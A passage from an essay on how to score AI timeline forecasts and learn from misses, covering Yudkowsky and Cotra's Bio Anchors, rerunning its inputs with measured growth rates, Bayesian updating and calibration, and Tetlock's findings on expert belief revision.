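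It is better to treat "I don't know" as an abstention and leave it unscored than to give it a zero. Under the logarithmic score, only someone who was certain of the right answer gets zero. Yudkowsky has since said that one can do better by admitting ignorance than by saying wrong things, and that may well be true in the sense of not misleading anyone. But if AI arrives by 2030, someone who only said "I don't know" in 2021 will not have forecast it better than Cotra, who gave it 8%.

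"Your dates are too late" is a limited claim, most naturally read as meaning that the event will probably come before the other forecaster's median. The other forecaster gave that a 50% chance by definition, so even a critic who was certain of it can gain a factor of at most two. How much the critic can lose depends on how confident they are.

| Critic's confidence that the median is too late | Gain if the event comes before the median | Loss if it comes after the median or never |
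|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.5 bits | 0.7 bits |
| 90% | 0.8 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | Unlimited |

This limit holds however early the event comes. Bio Anchors would lose 3.3 bits if it came by 2032, but a critic who had said only "before 2053" wouldn't get the extra credit, because they never said how much earlier. A critic who had made the bolder claim "before 2040" could have gained up to two bits, because Bio Anchors gave that a 25% chance.

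A critic who doesn't state a confidence can avoid the result in the last column. If transformative AI arrives by 2032, Yudkowsky's admirers can say he meant about 2030 and claim a factor of 5.7. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2040, they can say he meant 2045 and concede a factor of only 1.3. No single forecast could have had both results. Cotra's forecast can't be reinterpreted this way, because she published a probability for every year.

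Christiano proposed a rule against this in 2021. In a dialogue with Yudkowsky, he predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would do worse than other companies exposed to AI. He said Yudkowsky was welcome to predict the opposite, but if Yudkowsky didn't, he couldn't claim afterwards to have been proved right. Yudkowsky made no opposing prediction, but thought readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. A precise forecast can therefore be usefully tested without a precise opposing forecast, as long as there is a public benchmark.

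Bio Anchors has such benchmarks. In Epoch AI's comparison, Metaculus forecasters gave a 29% chance of arrival by 2030 and Bio Anchors gave 8%, so arrival by then would favour the Metaculus forecasters by 3.6 to one. The test is rough because the Metaculus forecast is newer and concerns a different event, but nobody has to guess what the forecasters meant. A reviewer who wants to score Yudkowsky should choose one reading of his remarks now and keep to it whether AI comes early or late.

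Yudkowsky stayed vague because he feared that any probabilities he stated would be worse than his intuitions, and because he thought that Cotra's many alternative calculations would make her report seem more authoritative than it was. These are respectable reasons for not publishing a number, but a forecaster who doesn't publish one shouldn't get credit for a good one. If critics penalise only the people who state probabilities, fewer people will state them.

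### Final accuracy or sound reasoning

Critics and defenders of Bio Anchors disagree about what makes a forecast good. Some critics judge a forecast by its final accuracy. One retells the story of a retired engineer who fixes a machine by making a chalk mark on it, then bills $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. In this analogy, the 169-page report corresponds to the $5 mark. Cotra's defenders think that a forecaster who reasoned well deserves credit even when an unlikely outcome follows, and that denying this is outcome bias.

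With only one outcome, the accuracy standard is very unreliable. Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 8% chance and another gives it 16%, as in the Olympiad bet. If the true chance is 16%, the event still fails to happen 84% of the time, and the forecaster who said 8% then gets the better score. Judging forecasters only by their reasoning has a different problem, because almost any forecaster can blame a miss on bad luck, and a single outcome can rarely prove them wrong.

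Many outcomes bring the two standards together. Suppose the same pair give 8% and 16% to each of 100 unrelated events.

| Events that happen | Forecaster ahead | Lead | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | The one who said 8% | 4.1 bits | 17 |
| 12 | The one who said 16% | 0.5 bits | 1.4 |
| 16 | The one who said 16% | 5.0 bits | 31 |

Each question provides only about a twentieth of a bit of evidence on average, so it takes around a hundred questions to tell the two forecasters apart with any confidence. Bad luck also becomes a less plausible explanation as misses accumulate. If a forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each, and those probabilities are right, five or more of the events will happen only about 1 time in 600.

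The dispute over Bio Anchors concerns only one event, so someone who judges by accuracy alone should at least look at everything each forecaster has said. Yudkowsky's record includes some bad misses. In the essay he quotes his own estimate from 1999, when he was a teenager, that self-improving AI would transcend humanity in 2020. He replies that he has since changed his argument and that people should judge the new one separately. That is a reasonable defence, but it asks people to judge his reasoning rather than his record, and anyone who accepts it has to let Cotra defend herself the same way.

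The reasoning on each side has so far held up only in part. Cotra was closer about how AI would advance, and Astral Codex Ten credits her with foreseeing that it would improve smoothly and measurably as computation grew. Yudkowsky suspected in 2021 that GPT-type models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, and he expected researchers to find a fundamentally different approach if the existing one was slow to pay off. Astral Codex Ten judges that by early 2026 no such shift had occurred and the scaling trends had mostly continued. But Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates required only that existing methods work quickly or that better ones replace them. The review calls this reasoning "basically on the mark", and his timing was probably closer than Cotra's.

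## Tracing a missed date to its assumptions

A score shows how badly a forecast did, but not why. If the forecast came from a model, a reviewer can look for the cause by separating the model's inputs (the numbers its author chose) from its structure (the rules that turn those numbers into a date). The reviewer replaces one input with the value later measured, leaves the rest alone, runs the model again and notes how far the date moves. After testing each input this way, the reviewer replaces them all at once. If the model still gives the wrong date, the fault is in its structure.

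Bio Anchors is a good forecast to trace to its assumptions because Cotra published her inputs and code. Its median of 2053 hasn't been proven wrong yet, so rerunning the model can only show why it is so much later than most newer forecasts.

### How Bio Anchors reaches a date

The model combines two estimates: how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and when a developer will be able to afford that much.

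To estimate the amount of computation, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has no single answer, so she used six answers, which she called anchors. The table gives Epoch AI's summary of the anchors, with the weights that the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn lists in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022).

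| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Central estimate, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that gets feedback within minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
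| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long one 20%. The horizon is the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. With a longer horizon, evaluating each change takes more compute, which is why the estimates for the three brain-sized networks differ by a factor of 100,000.

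For affordability, Cotra projected three trends, which multiply together:

effective computation = money spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency matters because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. In an example from Open Philanthropy, one operation with 2025 software may do as much as ten with 2020 software.

Cotra expected spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. After 2025, spending therefore grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, computation per dollar by 1.32 and algorithmic efficiency by about 1.3, so effective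 computation grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. For each year, the model calculates the probability that the affordable computation has reached the amount required.

### Putting in the measured growth rates

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Bio Anchors with a model in which AI speeds up AI research. Two years later John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with measurements by Epoch AI, and Astral Codex Ten applied the comparison to Bio Anchors. Effective computation had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, with physical computation growing by a factor of 3.6 and algorithms becoming 3.0 times as efficient. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and prices, but had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year.

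Astral Codex Ten says that Cotra and Davidson had expected total growth of 3.6 times a year. That is probably a slip, because the review gives the same figure for the actual growth of physical computation alone. Crox puts the total in Davidson's original model at about 2.5, close to the 2.4 that Cotra's assumptions imply.

The gap matters so much because training compute has to grow by such a large factor. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. The middle of Cotra's range for transformative AI is around 10³⁵, which is 10¹² times as many. If training compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, it takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ *g* years to grow that much.

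| Yearly growth in effective computation | Years to grow by a factor of 10¹² | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

Growth of 2.5 times a year gives a date close to the model's actual median, which is another reason to think 3.6 is a slip. After ten years, growth of 10.7 times a year leads to about two million times as much effective computation as growth of 2.5 times a year.

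We can use a simplified version of the model to see which input moves the date. It assumes a requirement of exactly 10³⁵ operations and ignores Cotra's upper limits. Her forecasts of spending and prices were close, so physical computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year until 2025 in every row of the next table.

| Algorithmic progress, per year | Physical computation after 2025, per year | Date |
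|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.9 times | 2047 |
| 3.0 times until 2025, then 1.3 | 1.9 times | 2043 |
| 3.0 times | 1.9 times | 2034 |
| 1.3 times | 3.6 times | 2038 |
| 3.0 times | 3.6 times | 2032 |

Algorithmic progress moves the date most, by 13 years on its own, which supports Astral Codex Ten's diagnosis. But only four of those years come from progress that had happened by 2025. The other nine depend on the forecast that the faster rate will continue.

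How much of the miss a reviewer attributes to an input also depends on the order in which the inputs are replaced. Faster growth in physical computation brings the date forward by nine years if the reviewer enters it first, but by only two if the reviewer has already corrected the algorithms, because that correction has already moved the date closer. A reviewer should therefore report the effect of each replacement alone and of all of them together.

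Crox's own rerun had a similar complication, because he changed more than the growth rates. Davidson's model originally predicted AI able to do every economic task around 2040. Using the measured growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. Crox also guessed that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, so he cut the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations. That change alone gave 2032, and both together gave late 2028. After he allowed for slower growth as costs rise, his scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

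Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers, but about half of the shift came from Crox's guess about automation, which he calls the more debatable of the two changes. The measured growth rates alone support a date in the mid-2030s.

### Why the algorithmic estimate was low

Cotra wrote in 2020 that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model. She relied mostly on one study, in which Hernandez and Brown retrained image classifiers designed between 2012 and 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The 2019 classifier needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved roughly every 16 months.

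She then assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than that. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark like image classification, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" about the size of this adjustment and that some readers would want to adjust the other way.

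Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Progress is faster at the frontier than on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and matching AlexNet had become one of those easy tasks.

The study's halving time of 16 months is equivalent to a 1.7-fold improvement per year. Using that rate without Cotra's adjustment moves the simplified model's date from 2047 to 2041, and using the measured 3.0-fold rate moves it to 2034. The adjustment therefore accounts for nearly half of the 13 years, and the choice of study for the rest.

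Accounting for uncertainty in the growth rates would also have helped. Hobbhahn argued in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for algorithmic progress and for the rate at which prices fall, instead of distributions that change over time. Bio Anchors spread its uncertainty over the anchors but treated the growth rates as known. If Cotra had allowed for values of 1.3, 1.7 and 3.0, the simplified model would have produced dates from 2034 to 2047, even before she considered any uncertainty about the brain. The full model would then have put the probability of arrival by 2032 above the 10% it gave.

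Hobbhahn also reran the model. He assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years. Where Cotra had assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as many operations per second as a brain, he assumed about a third as many. He cut the weight on the evolution anchor to 3% and on the genome anchor to 1%. His median was 2036. He had two more years of data than Cotra, but he published well before the current forecasts of around 2030 became common, so hindsight can't explain his criticism.

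### Whether a good rerun is luck

Some critics reject the whole exercise because they think the anchors have nothing to do with how AI develops. They most often cite the evolution anchor, which assumes that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ of these ancestors were alive at any time. They argue that if the method behind this anchor is unsound, the more sensible-looking anchors deserve no trust either, and correcting the growth rates only makes an arbitrary calculation produce a fashionable date.

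Astral Codex Ten replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. This is a good answer to complaints about nematodes, but it doesn't show that the middle anchor is right. Astral Codex Ten also concedes that the result may have been luck.

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whose argument appears in *Open Thread 422*, found a more specific weakness. Cotra estimated that machine learning was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and how solar panels compare with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Yet by Cotra's own assumptions, algorithms improve 50-fold to 1,000-fold in twenty years, so the gap with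 the brain should have changed greatly over that time. The comparisons therefore provide little evidence about how efficient machine learning was in 2020.

The rerun can't settle this, because its date barely depends on the anchor. If effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, it reaches 10³³ operations in 2030 and 10³⁷ in 2034. A requirement 10,000 times larger delays the date by only four years, so a result near 2030 is very weak evidence that Cotra's middle anchor is correct. That result also matches only other people's forecasts, and some of those forecasters got their dates by putting their own numbers into Cotra's model.

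A better test of the anchors will come as effective computation reaches each one. If it has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, it passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ operations around 2025, and the economic acceleration that defines transformative AI has not come. That counts against the lifetime anchor, though the forecast gave it only 5% of the weight. At the same growth rate, effective computation would reach the short-horizon anchor around 2029.

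Climate scientists are much better placed to trace a miss to its assumptions. Their models use physics to calculate warming from greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between the projected and actual influences on the climate. Some projections had missed because people emitted more or less than the modellers expected, even though the physics was sound. This test works because scientists can measure temperature every year. A reviewer of Bio Anchors can check the growth rates, which correspond to the emissions, but has no measured outcome for checking the rule that turns computation into transformative AI.

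Critics also fault the structure of Bio Anchors for counting only the computation used in training. Around 2024, developers began to train "reasoning models", which improve their answers by doing more computation while they work on a problem (test-time computation). Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, as it did in the two years before. The critics see reasoning models as the kind of change in method that makes it unsafe to extrapolate computation.

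Defenders reply that long answers soon require a lot of computation, so test-time computation gives a limited boost. Astral Codex Ten adds that the boost is probably too small to matter much over twelve orders of magnitude. This is a fair defence of the date, since even a hundredfold gain would bring it forward by only about two years at the measured growth rate. It doesn't defend the forecasting model's structure as well. A reviewer could count reasoning models as algorithmic progress, but if every unexpected improvement is counted that way, no discovery could count against the forecasting model.

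### The corrected inputs are ageing too

Crox's measurements end in early 2025, and evidence from late 2026 suggests that progress has sped up since. OpenAI published figures for how well 13 of its models predict unseen text from the company's own code after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting text. Cotra helped to analyse these figures for the evaluation group METR. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

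The error also falls when a developer uses more computation, so this doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) also points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that a model finished around March 2026 combined two years of research at once. On this less dramatic account, the sharp fall was OpenAI catching up. But even if we spread the improvement evenly over the years since 2022, the yearly rate is roughly double the one before February 2026. Catching up can explain why the fall was so sudden, but progress still looks faster than it did when Crox wrote.

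Anthropic's figures suggest that algorithms contributed more than the corrected inputs imply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That is less than 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3 used, whereas six years of growth at 3.6 times a year would have given about 2,200 times as much. Other companies may have trained larger models, so this doesn't refute the 3.6 growth rate, but it shows that a developer could reach the frontier with less compute. Kaplan also notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems, so it misses much of what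 made reasoning models better.

Researchers disagree about whether the speed-up will continue. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says AI is already much better at AI research than he had realised, and he now expects that research to be fully automated sooner. He thinks AI's labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress. If he is right, the rate of algorithmic progress should rise as AI improves, and a model like Bio Anchors, which fixes that rate in advance, has the wrong structure. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer suspects a one-off change. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so each company may have gained once from training its models to reason.

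The disagreement affects the date less than one might expect. If algorithms improve ninefold a year from 2026 instead of threefold, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the simplified model with the other corrected inputs gives 2030 instead of 2032. Half the distance in the model is already covered by 2026, so a new growth rate has less time to make a difference.

### Choosing the input that rescues the model

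A model with several uncertain inputs can produce almost any date, so a reviewer who already knows which date to aim for will always find a way to reach it. With Cotra's growth rates, the simplified model gives 2047. Any one of these changes would bring it to 2032:

- algorithms improve 4.1 times a year;
- transformative AI needs only 10²⁹ operations;
- physical computation grows 13 times a year after 2025.

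We can't tell from the date which change is right, but separate measurements can help. Epoch AI's figure of 3.0 for algorithms is fairly close to 4.1, while its 3.6 for physical computation is far below 13. Nobody can yet measure how many operations transformative AI needs. The algorithmic explanation is therefore the best supported of the three, but the measured value alone gives 2034, not 2032. A reviewer who raised it to 4.1 to remove that difference would be choosing the value to match the date.

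Rerunning a model with one input changed also assumes that its author would have left the other inputs alone. If Cotra had used faster algorithmic progress in 2020 and got a date in the 2030s, she might have looked harder for reasons to raise the computation requirement, because many of her readers would have found so early a date absurd. But she knew of only one other systematic study of algorithmic progress, and it pointed to similar or slightly slower rates, so she didn't ignore better evidence to get a date that readers would accept.

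The best protection is to list every input before looking up any measurements, then replace them all with measured values, including those that make the date later. Hobbhahn says he would have argued for longer timelines if his corrections had pointed that way. One of them did, because he thought chip prices would fall more slowly than Cotra assumed. He later decided this was probably wrong because he had overlooked how much AI developers gain from less precise but faster arithmetic. Kannegieter, who reviewed Davidson's model, offered five arguments for a later median. If AI progress had stalled, a reviewer could have picked one of those five and declared the model sound, just as reviewers now do with algorithmic progress.

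## Deciding which beliefs to change, and by how much

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem about 28 years before the surveyed researchers' median date. A researcher who gave a date like that could draw several lessons from the miss. Perhaps they wrongly assumed that original mathematics needs abilities AI would acquire late. Perhaps they forecast poorly on any subject. They may also need to revise their forecasts of other events, such as the automation of office work, or be less confident in general.

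A forecaster surprised by a single early arrival could conclude either that AI is moving faster than they thought or that they have been overconfident. In the first case, they should bring their other dates forward, which makes very late arrivals less likely, but in the second they should spread their probability more widely, which makes very late arrivals more likely. With many forecasts, a reviewer can tell the two problems apart, because dates that are generally too late produce mostly early surprises, while distributions that are too narrow produce surprises in both directions.

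### A slow model and a fast one

Suppose a forecaster gives 70% credence to a slow model of AI progress and 30% to a fast one. Some event has a 10% chance of happening by a certain date under the slow model and a 60% chance under the fast one.

| Model | Credence beforehand | Chance of arrival by the date | Credence if the event arrives | Credence if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70% | 10% | 28% | 84% |
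| Fast | 30% | 60% | 72% | 16% |

The chance that the slow model is right and the event arrives is 70% × 10%, or 7%. For the fast model it is 30% × 60%, or 18%. The forecaster therefore gives the event a 25% chance of arriving. If it arrives, the probability that the slow model is right falls from 70% to 7 ÷ 25, or 28%. If it doesn't, that probability rises to 63 ÷ 75, or 84%.

Arrival would cut the slow model by 42 points and non-arrival would raise it by only 14, but non-arrival is three times as likely. The average of the two possible results is 25% × 28% + 75% × 84%, which is 70%, exactly where the forecaster began. This holds for any hypothesis *H* and any possible evidence *E*:

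*P*(*H*) = *P*(*E*) × *P*(*H* given *E*) + *P*(not *E*) × *P*(*H* given not *E*).

Conservation of expected evidence means that if an arrival would count against the slow model, a non-arrival must count in its favour. A forecaster therefore can't coherently plan to dismiss an early arrival as a fluke while counting a decade without an arrival as confirmation.

Forecasters' current credence should equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later. The forecaster in the example can predict, with 75% confidence, that their credence in the slow model will rise, but they should still expect it to be 70% on average. If they expect a different average, they should change their credence now. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* states the rule slightly too strongly when it says "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update."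 Well-known forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. FutureSearch finds that most of those it tracks moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, that several moved them later during 2025, and that everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again.

A forecaster who is certain of the slow model stays at 100% credence whatever the result, and has to attribute an arrival to bad luck. A forecaster who starts at 99% drops to 94% after one arrival, 73% after a second and 31% after a third, provided the events are independent of each other given whichever model is true.

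The calculation also assumes that one of the two models is right. If the slow model had given the event a 1% chance and the fast model 2%, the event happening would double the odds on the fast model, but it would be more sensible to conclude that both models were bad. This is a reason to keep some credence for the possibility that neither is right.

The result can also change the forecast for events that are still open. Suppose a later milestone has a 20% chance under the slow model and an 80% chance under the fast one. The forecaster initially gives it a 38% chance, which rises to 63% if the first event arrives and falls to 30% if it doesn't. If both models had given the later milestone the same probability, the first event would not have changed its forecast, however surprising that event was.

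### Learning from one's own record

It is harder to learn that one is a bad forecaster, for a reason A. P. Dawid set out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). He considered a coherent Bayesian, someone whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who updates them by Bayes' theorem. Every day this person states the chance of rain tomorrow, and they always learn the result before making the next forecast. A critic picks days to check, using any rule that decides before a day's weather is known whether to include it. Dawid proved that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the claim that, as the number of chosen days grows, the gap between the share of those days with rain and the average stated chance of rain will shrink to zero.

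For example, suppose the forecaster names a median each day for the next day's temperature. By definition, they think the temperature has a 50% chance of exceeding it, given everything they know, including how their earlier medians turned out. In their own view, then, the results are like flips of a fair coin. If 80 of the first 100 temperatures exceed their medians, they had given that outcome a chance of less than one in a billion, yet they still have to regard the next result as a fair coin flip. As *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) summarises the result, such a Bayesian may learn something about the sequence of events from their miscalibration, but it can never give them a reason to change how they draw inferences.

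This seems to rule out a natural way of improving, which is to correct forecasts using one's past record. Suppose it rains on only 20% of the days for which a forecaster says 30%. Someone who uses the forecasts can read "30%" as 20%. But the forecaster had already seen their record when they said 30%, so if they now correct it to 20%, they are giving the same event two probabilities on the same information. Dawid concludes that forecasters who recalibrate in this way are incoherent, although he says no realistic forecaster would have so much faith in their own calibration.

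Bayesians have to be certain that their forecasts will be calibrated, and Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, doubts that this certainty is rational. An opponent who could make it snow exactly when the forecast chance of snow was below 50% would ruin any forecaster's calibration, and Oakes (1985) had already shown that no prior guarantees calibration whatever happens. Belot goes further by imagining two players who take turns extending the weather record by as many days as they like. The player who wants to ruin the forecaster's calibration can always succeed, whatever the other does, so failure is typical in the topological sense.

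This is a good reason not to take the certainty literally, but it is weak evidence of how often real forecasters fail. "Typical" in topology doesn't mean probable, and a weather forecast doesn't cause the opposite weather. AI companies do read forecasts, and might slow down because of one, but they aren't trying to make the forecaster wrong.

The difficulty is also smaller for long-range forecasts than for weather forecasts. Dawid's theorem needs each result to arrive before the next forecast, but someone who predicted the dates of twenty AI milestones in 2020 made every forecast before seeing any results. Dawid contrasts his set-up with Harrison's earlier work on forecasts of this kind, in which a person estimates quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR. The quantities seem unrelated, but the estimates are connected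 because one person made them all. If 80% of the true values checked so far are above that person's medians, they can coherently raise their medians for the remaining quantities.

To do this, a forecaster treats their own reliability as uncertain. Suppose someone's analysis gives each of several unrelated milestones a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. They are 80% confident that such events happen 10% of the time, but they think there is a 20% chance that they underrate early arrivals and that the true frequency is 30%. They should then give each milestone a probability of 80% × 10% + 20% × 30%, or 14%. If the first milestone arrives by 2030, their credence that they underrate early arrivals rises from 20% to 43%, and the probability of the next milestone rises to 19%. If the first doesn't arrive by then, the probability of the next falls to 13%. If four of the first ten arrive, the probability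 of the next is 26%.

A forecaster with any such doubts should therefore adjust the first forecast too, before there is a record to learn from. One miss shouldn't change much, since 14% became only 19%. How much it changes depends on how bad at forecasting the forecaster thought they might be. Someone who never considered that they might be bad at it can't learn this from the record by Bayes' theorem, and is in the same position as the person who was certain of the slow model. In practice, people can decide that they need a better set of hypotheses. Dawid says that when a model's forecasts appear miscalibrated, "the whole model is discredited".

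Correcting every forecast by the same amount can leave serious errors in place. Someone who always forecasts the overall frequency of rain can look well calibrated, but Dawid points out that a critic who checks only the days after a rainy day may find that it rains more often than forecast. An AI forecaster who dates mathematical milestones too late and robotic ones too early could likewise look well calibrated overall. Moving every date earlier after a surprise in mathematics would then make the robotics forecasts worse.

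### Experts who lost their bets

In studies collected in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds with how far Bayes' theorem implied they should. He asked specialists in world politics how confident they were in their understanding of a situation, how likely various outcomes were if they were right, and how likely the same outcomes were if the most influential rival view was right. From these answers he could calculate in advance how confident each expert should be after each outcome. Once the outcome was known, he asked them again how confident they were.

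Experts whose predictions had failed changed their minds much less than their own earlier answers required. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many. After a failure, the foxes made 59% of the required change and the hedgehogs 19%. If the event arrives, the probability of the slow model should fall from 70% to 28%. At those rates, a fox would lower it to about 45% and a hedgehog to about 62%.

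Experts who had been right were much more willing to raise their confidence than those who had been wrong were to lower it. This asymmetry is more harmful than updating too little in both directions. Suppose a hedgehog raises their confidence in the slow model by the full 14 points when the event doesn't arrive, but lowers it by only 8 when it does. Before the result is known, their expected gain is 75% × 14 − 25% × 8, or 8.5 points, so their confidence will tend to grow even if the model is no better than they first thought.

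In Tetlock's data, when experts reconsidered how much an outcome should count against their view, they mostly revised in favour of the view that had just failed. Some of these revisions may have been justified, because the benchmark was the experts' first answers, which were rough guesses about unfamiliar conditional probabilities. Someone may realise later, for good reasons, that an outcome was less damaging to their view than they had said. But honest reconsideration should also sometimes lead people to decide that an outcome was more damaging.

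Experts whose predictions had failed relied heavily on a handful of defences, and the more an expert relied on them, the less they updated. One defence was to claim they had been almost right. People who had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union could point to the coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded if the plotters had been more determined. Experts were much less interested in the close calls that had nearly ruined their successful predictions, a double standard Tetlock summed up as "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right" in the subtitle of his 1998 paper *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*.

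A near miss can still support the beliefs behind a forecast. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems finished one point short of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A forecaster who had expected gold that year was wrong, but was clearly closer to the truth about AI than someone who had expected no medal for a decade. To be consistent, forecasters who count near misses in their favour must also give themselves less credit for predictions that only narrowly came true.

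Another common defence was that only the timing was off. This defence is partly legitimate if the original forecast left room for the event to happen late. The table shows two forecasters who both gave an event an 80% chance of happening by 2030. The last column shows what each should believe if the event has not happened by then.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | After 2030 | Never | Chance it still happens, given none by 2030 |
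|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects it sooner or later | 80% | 15% | 5% | 75% |
| Expects it soon or not at all | 80% | 2% | 18% | 10% |

The forecaster who expected the event to happen eventually can reasonably say in 2031 that it is still likely, but the other can't, because their reasons for expecting it were also reasons for expecting it soon. For example, someone who believed that AI would improve rapidly until funding ran out in 2030 can't just move their forecast back five years once the money is gone.

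Suppose a forecaster gave an event an 80% chance by 2030 and a rival gave it 40%. If the event hasn't happened by then, its absence was three times as likely on the rival's view, so the forecaster should trust their own view of the pace correspondingly less, even if they still expect the event. Saying "only the timing was off" defends the claim that the event will happen, which may not have been in dispute. An AI timeline is a claim about dates, so this defence concedes that the forecast did badly. The defence is more credible when the steps leading up to the event are visibly happening and when the forecaster commits to a new distribution that could also prove wrong. A forecaster who uses it every few years without losing any confidence has made the forecast impossible to test.

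### What mathematics says about other work

The mathematical results of 2026 surprised nearly everyone, but people drew very different conclusions from them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made one of the largest changes to his forecast. Limitless Podcast's notes on an earlier interview record his forecast of a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that early in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

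He doesn't put a percentage on this, but suppose he gave superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance in the spring and gives it 60% now. To justify that change, the evidence from the months between must be six times as likely if superintelligence comes by 2030 as if it doesn't. That is as large as the difference between the fast and slow models above. A proof of a famous theorem is that informative only if people who expected superintelligence later also thought AI was very unlikely to find such proofs by 2026.

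Besides citing the proofs, Patel argues that AI research is the same kind of work as the mathematics AI already does well. A mathematical conjecture usually matters because it might lead people to new concepts, and he quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding deep new fields. But AI companies want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. An AI that tries many combinations of known ideas and keeps whatever improves the score would be more useful to them than to mathematicians. Better methods would then improve AI at everything else.

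The weak point is "the score". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds to Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game. He replies that pretraining loss, the error in predicting unseen text, is already a good measure, and that there are others, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He adds that methods developed for one task tend to work on others. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also generates images well.

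This argument is persuasive about pretraining, where progress is easy to measure. It is less persuasive about the abilities that today's AI lacks. Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve Millennium problems can't work as his video editor. If nobody can easily score the quality of editing, it isn't obvious that faster research would soon produce a good editor. He answers that a year of automated research would bring as much general improvement as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, but that is what a sceptic doubts.

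An invented example shows how much it matters which beliefs a forecaster changes. The forecaster divides credence among three views of AI and asks how likely AI is to automate most office work by 2035.

| View of AI progress | Credence before the proofs | Chance of a Millennium proof by 2026 | Credence after | Chance that office work is automated by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow everywhere | 50% | 5% | 9% | 5% |
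| Fast only where answers are easy to check | 30% | 50% | 55% | 15% |
| Fast everywhere | 20% | 50% | 36% | 80% |

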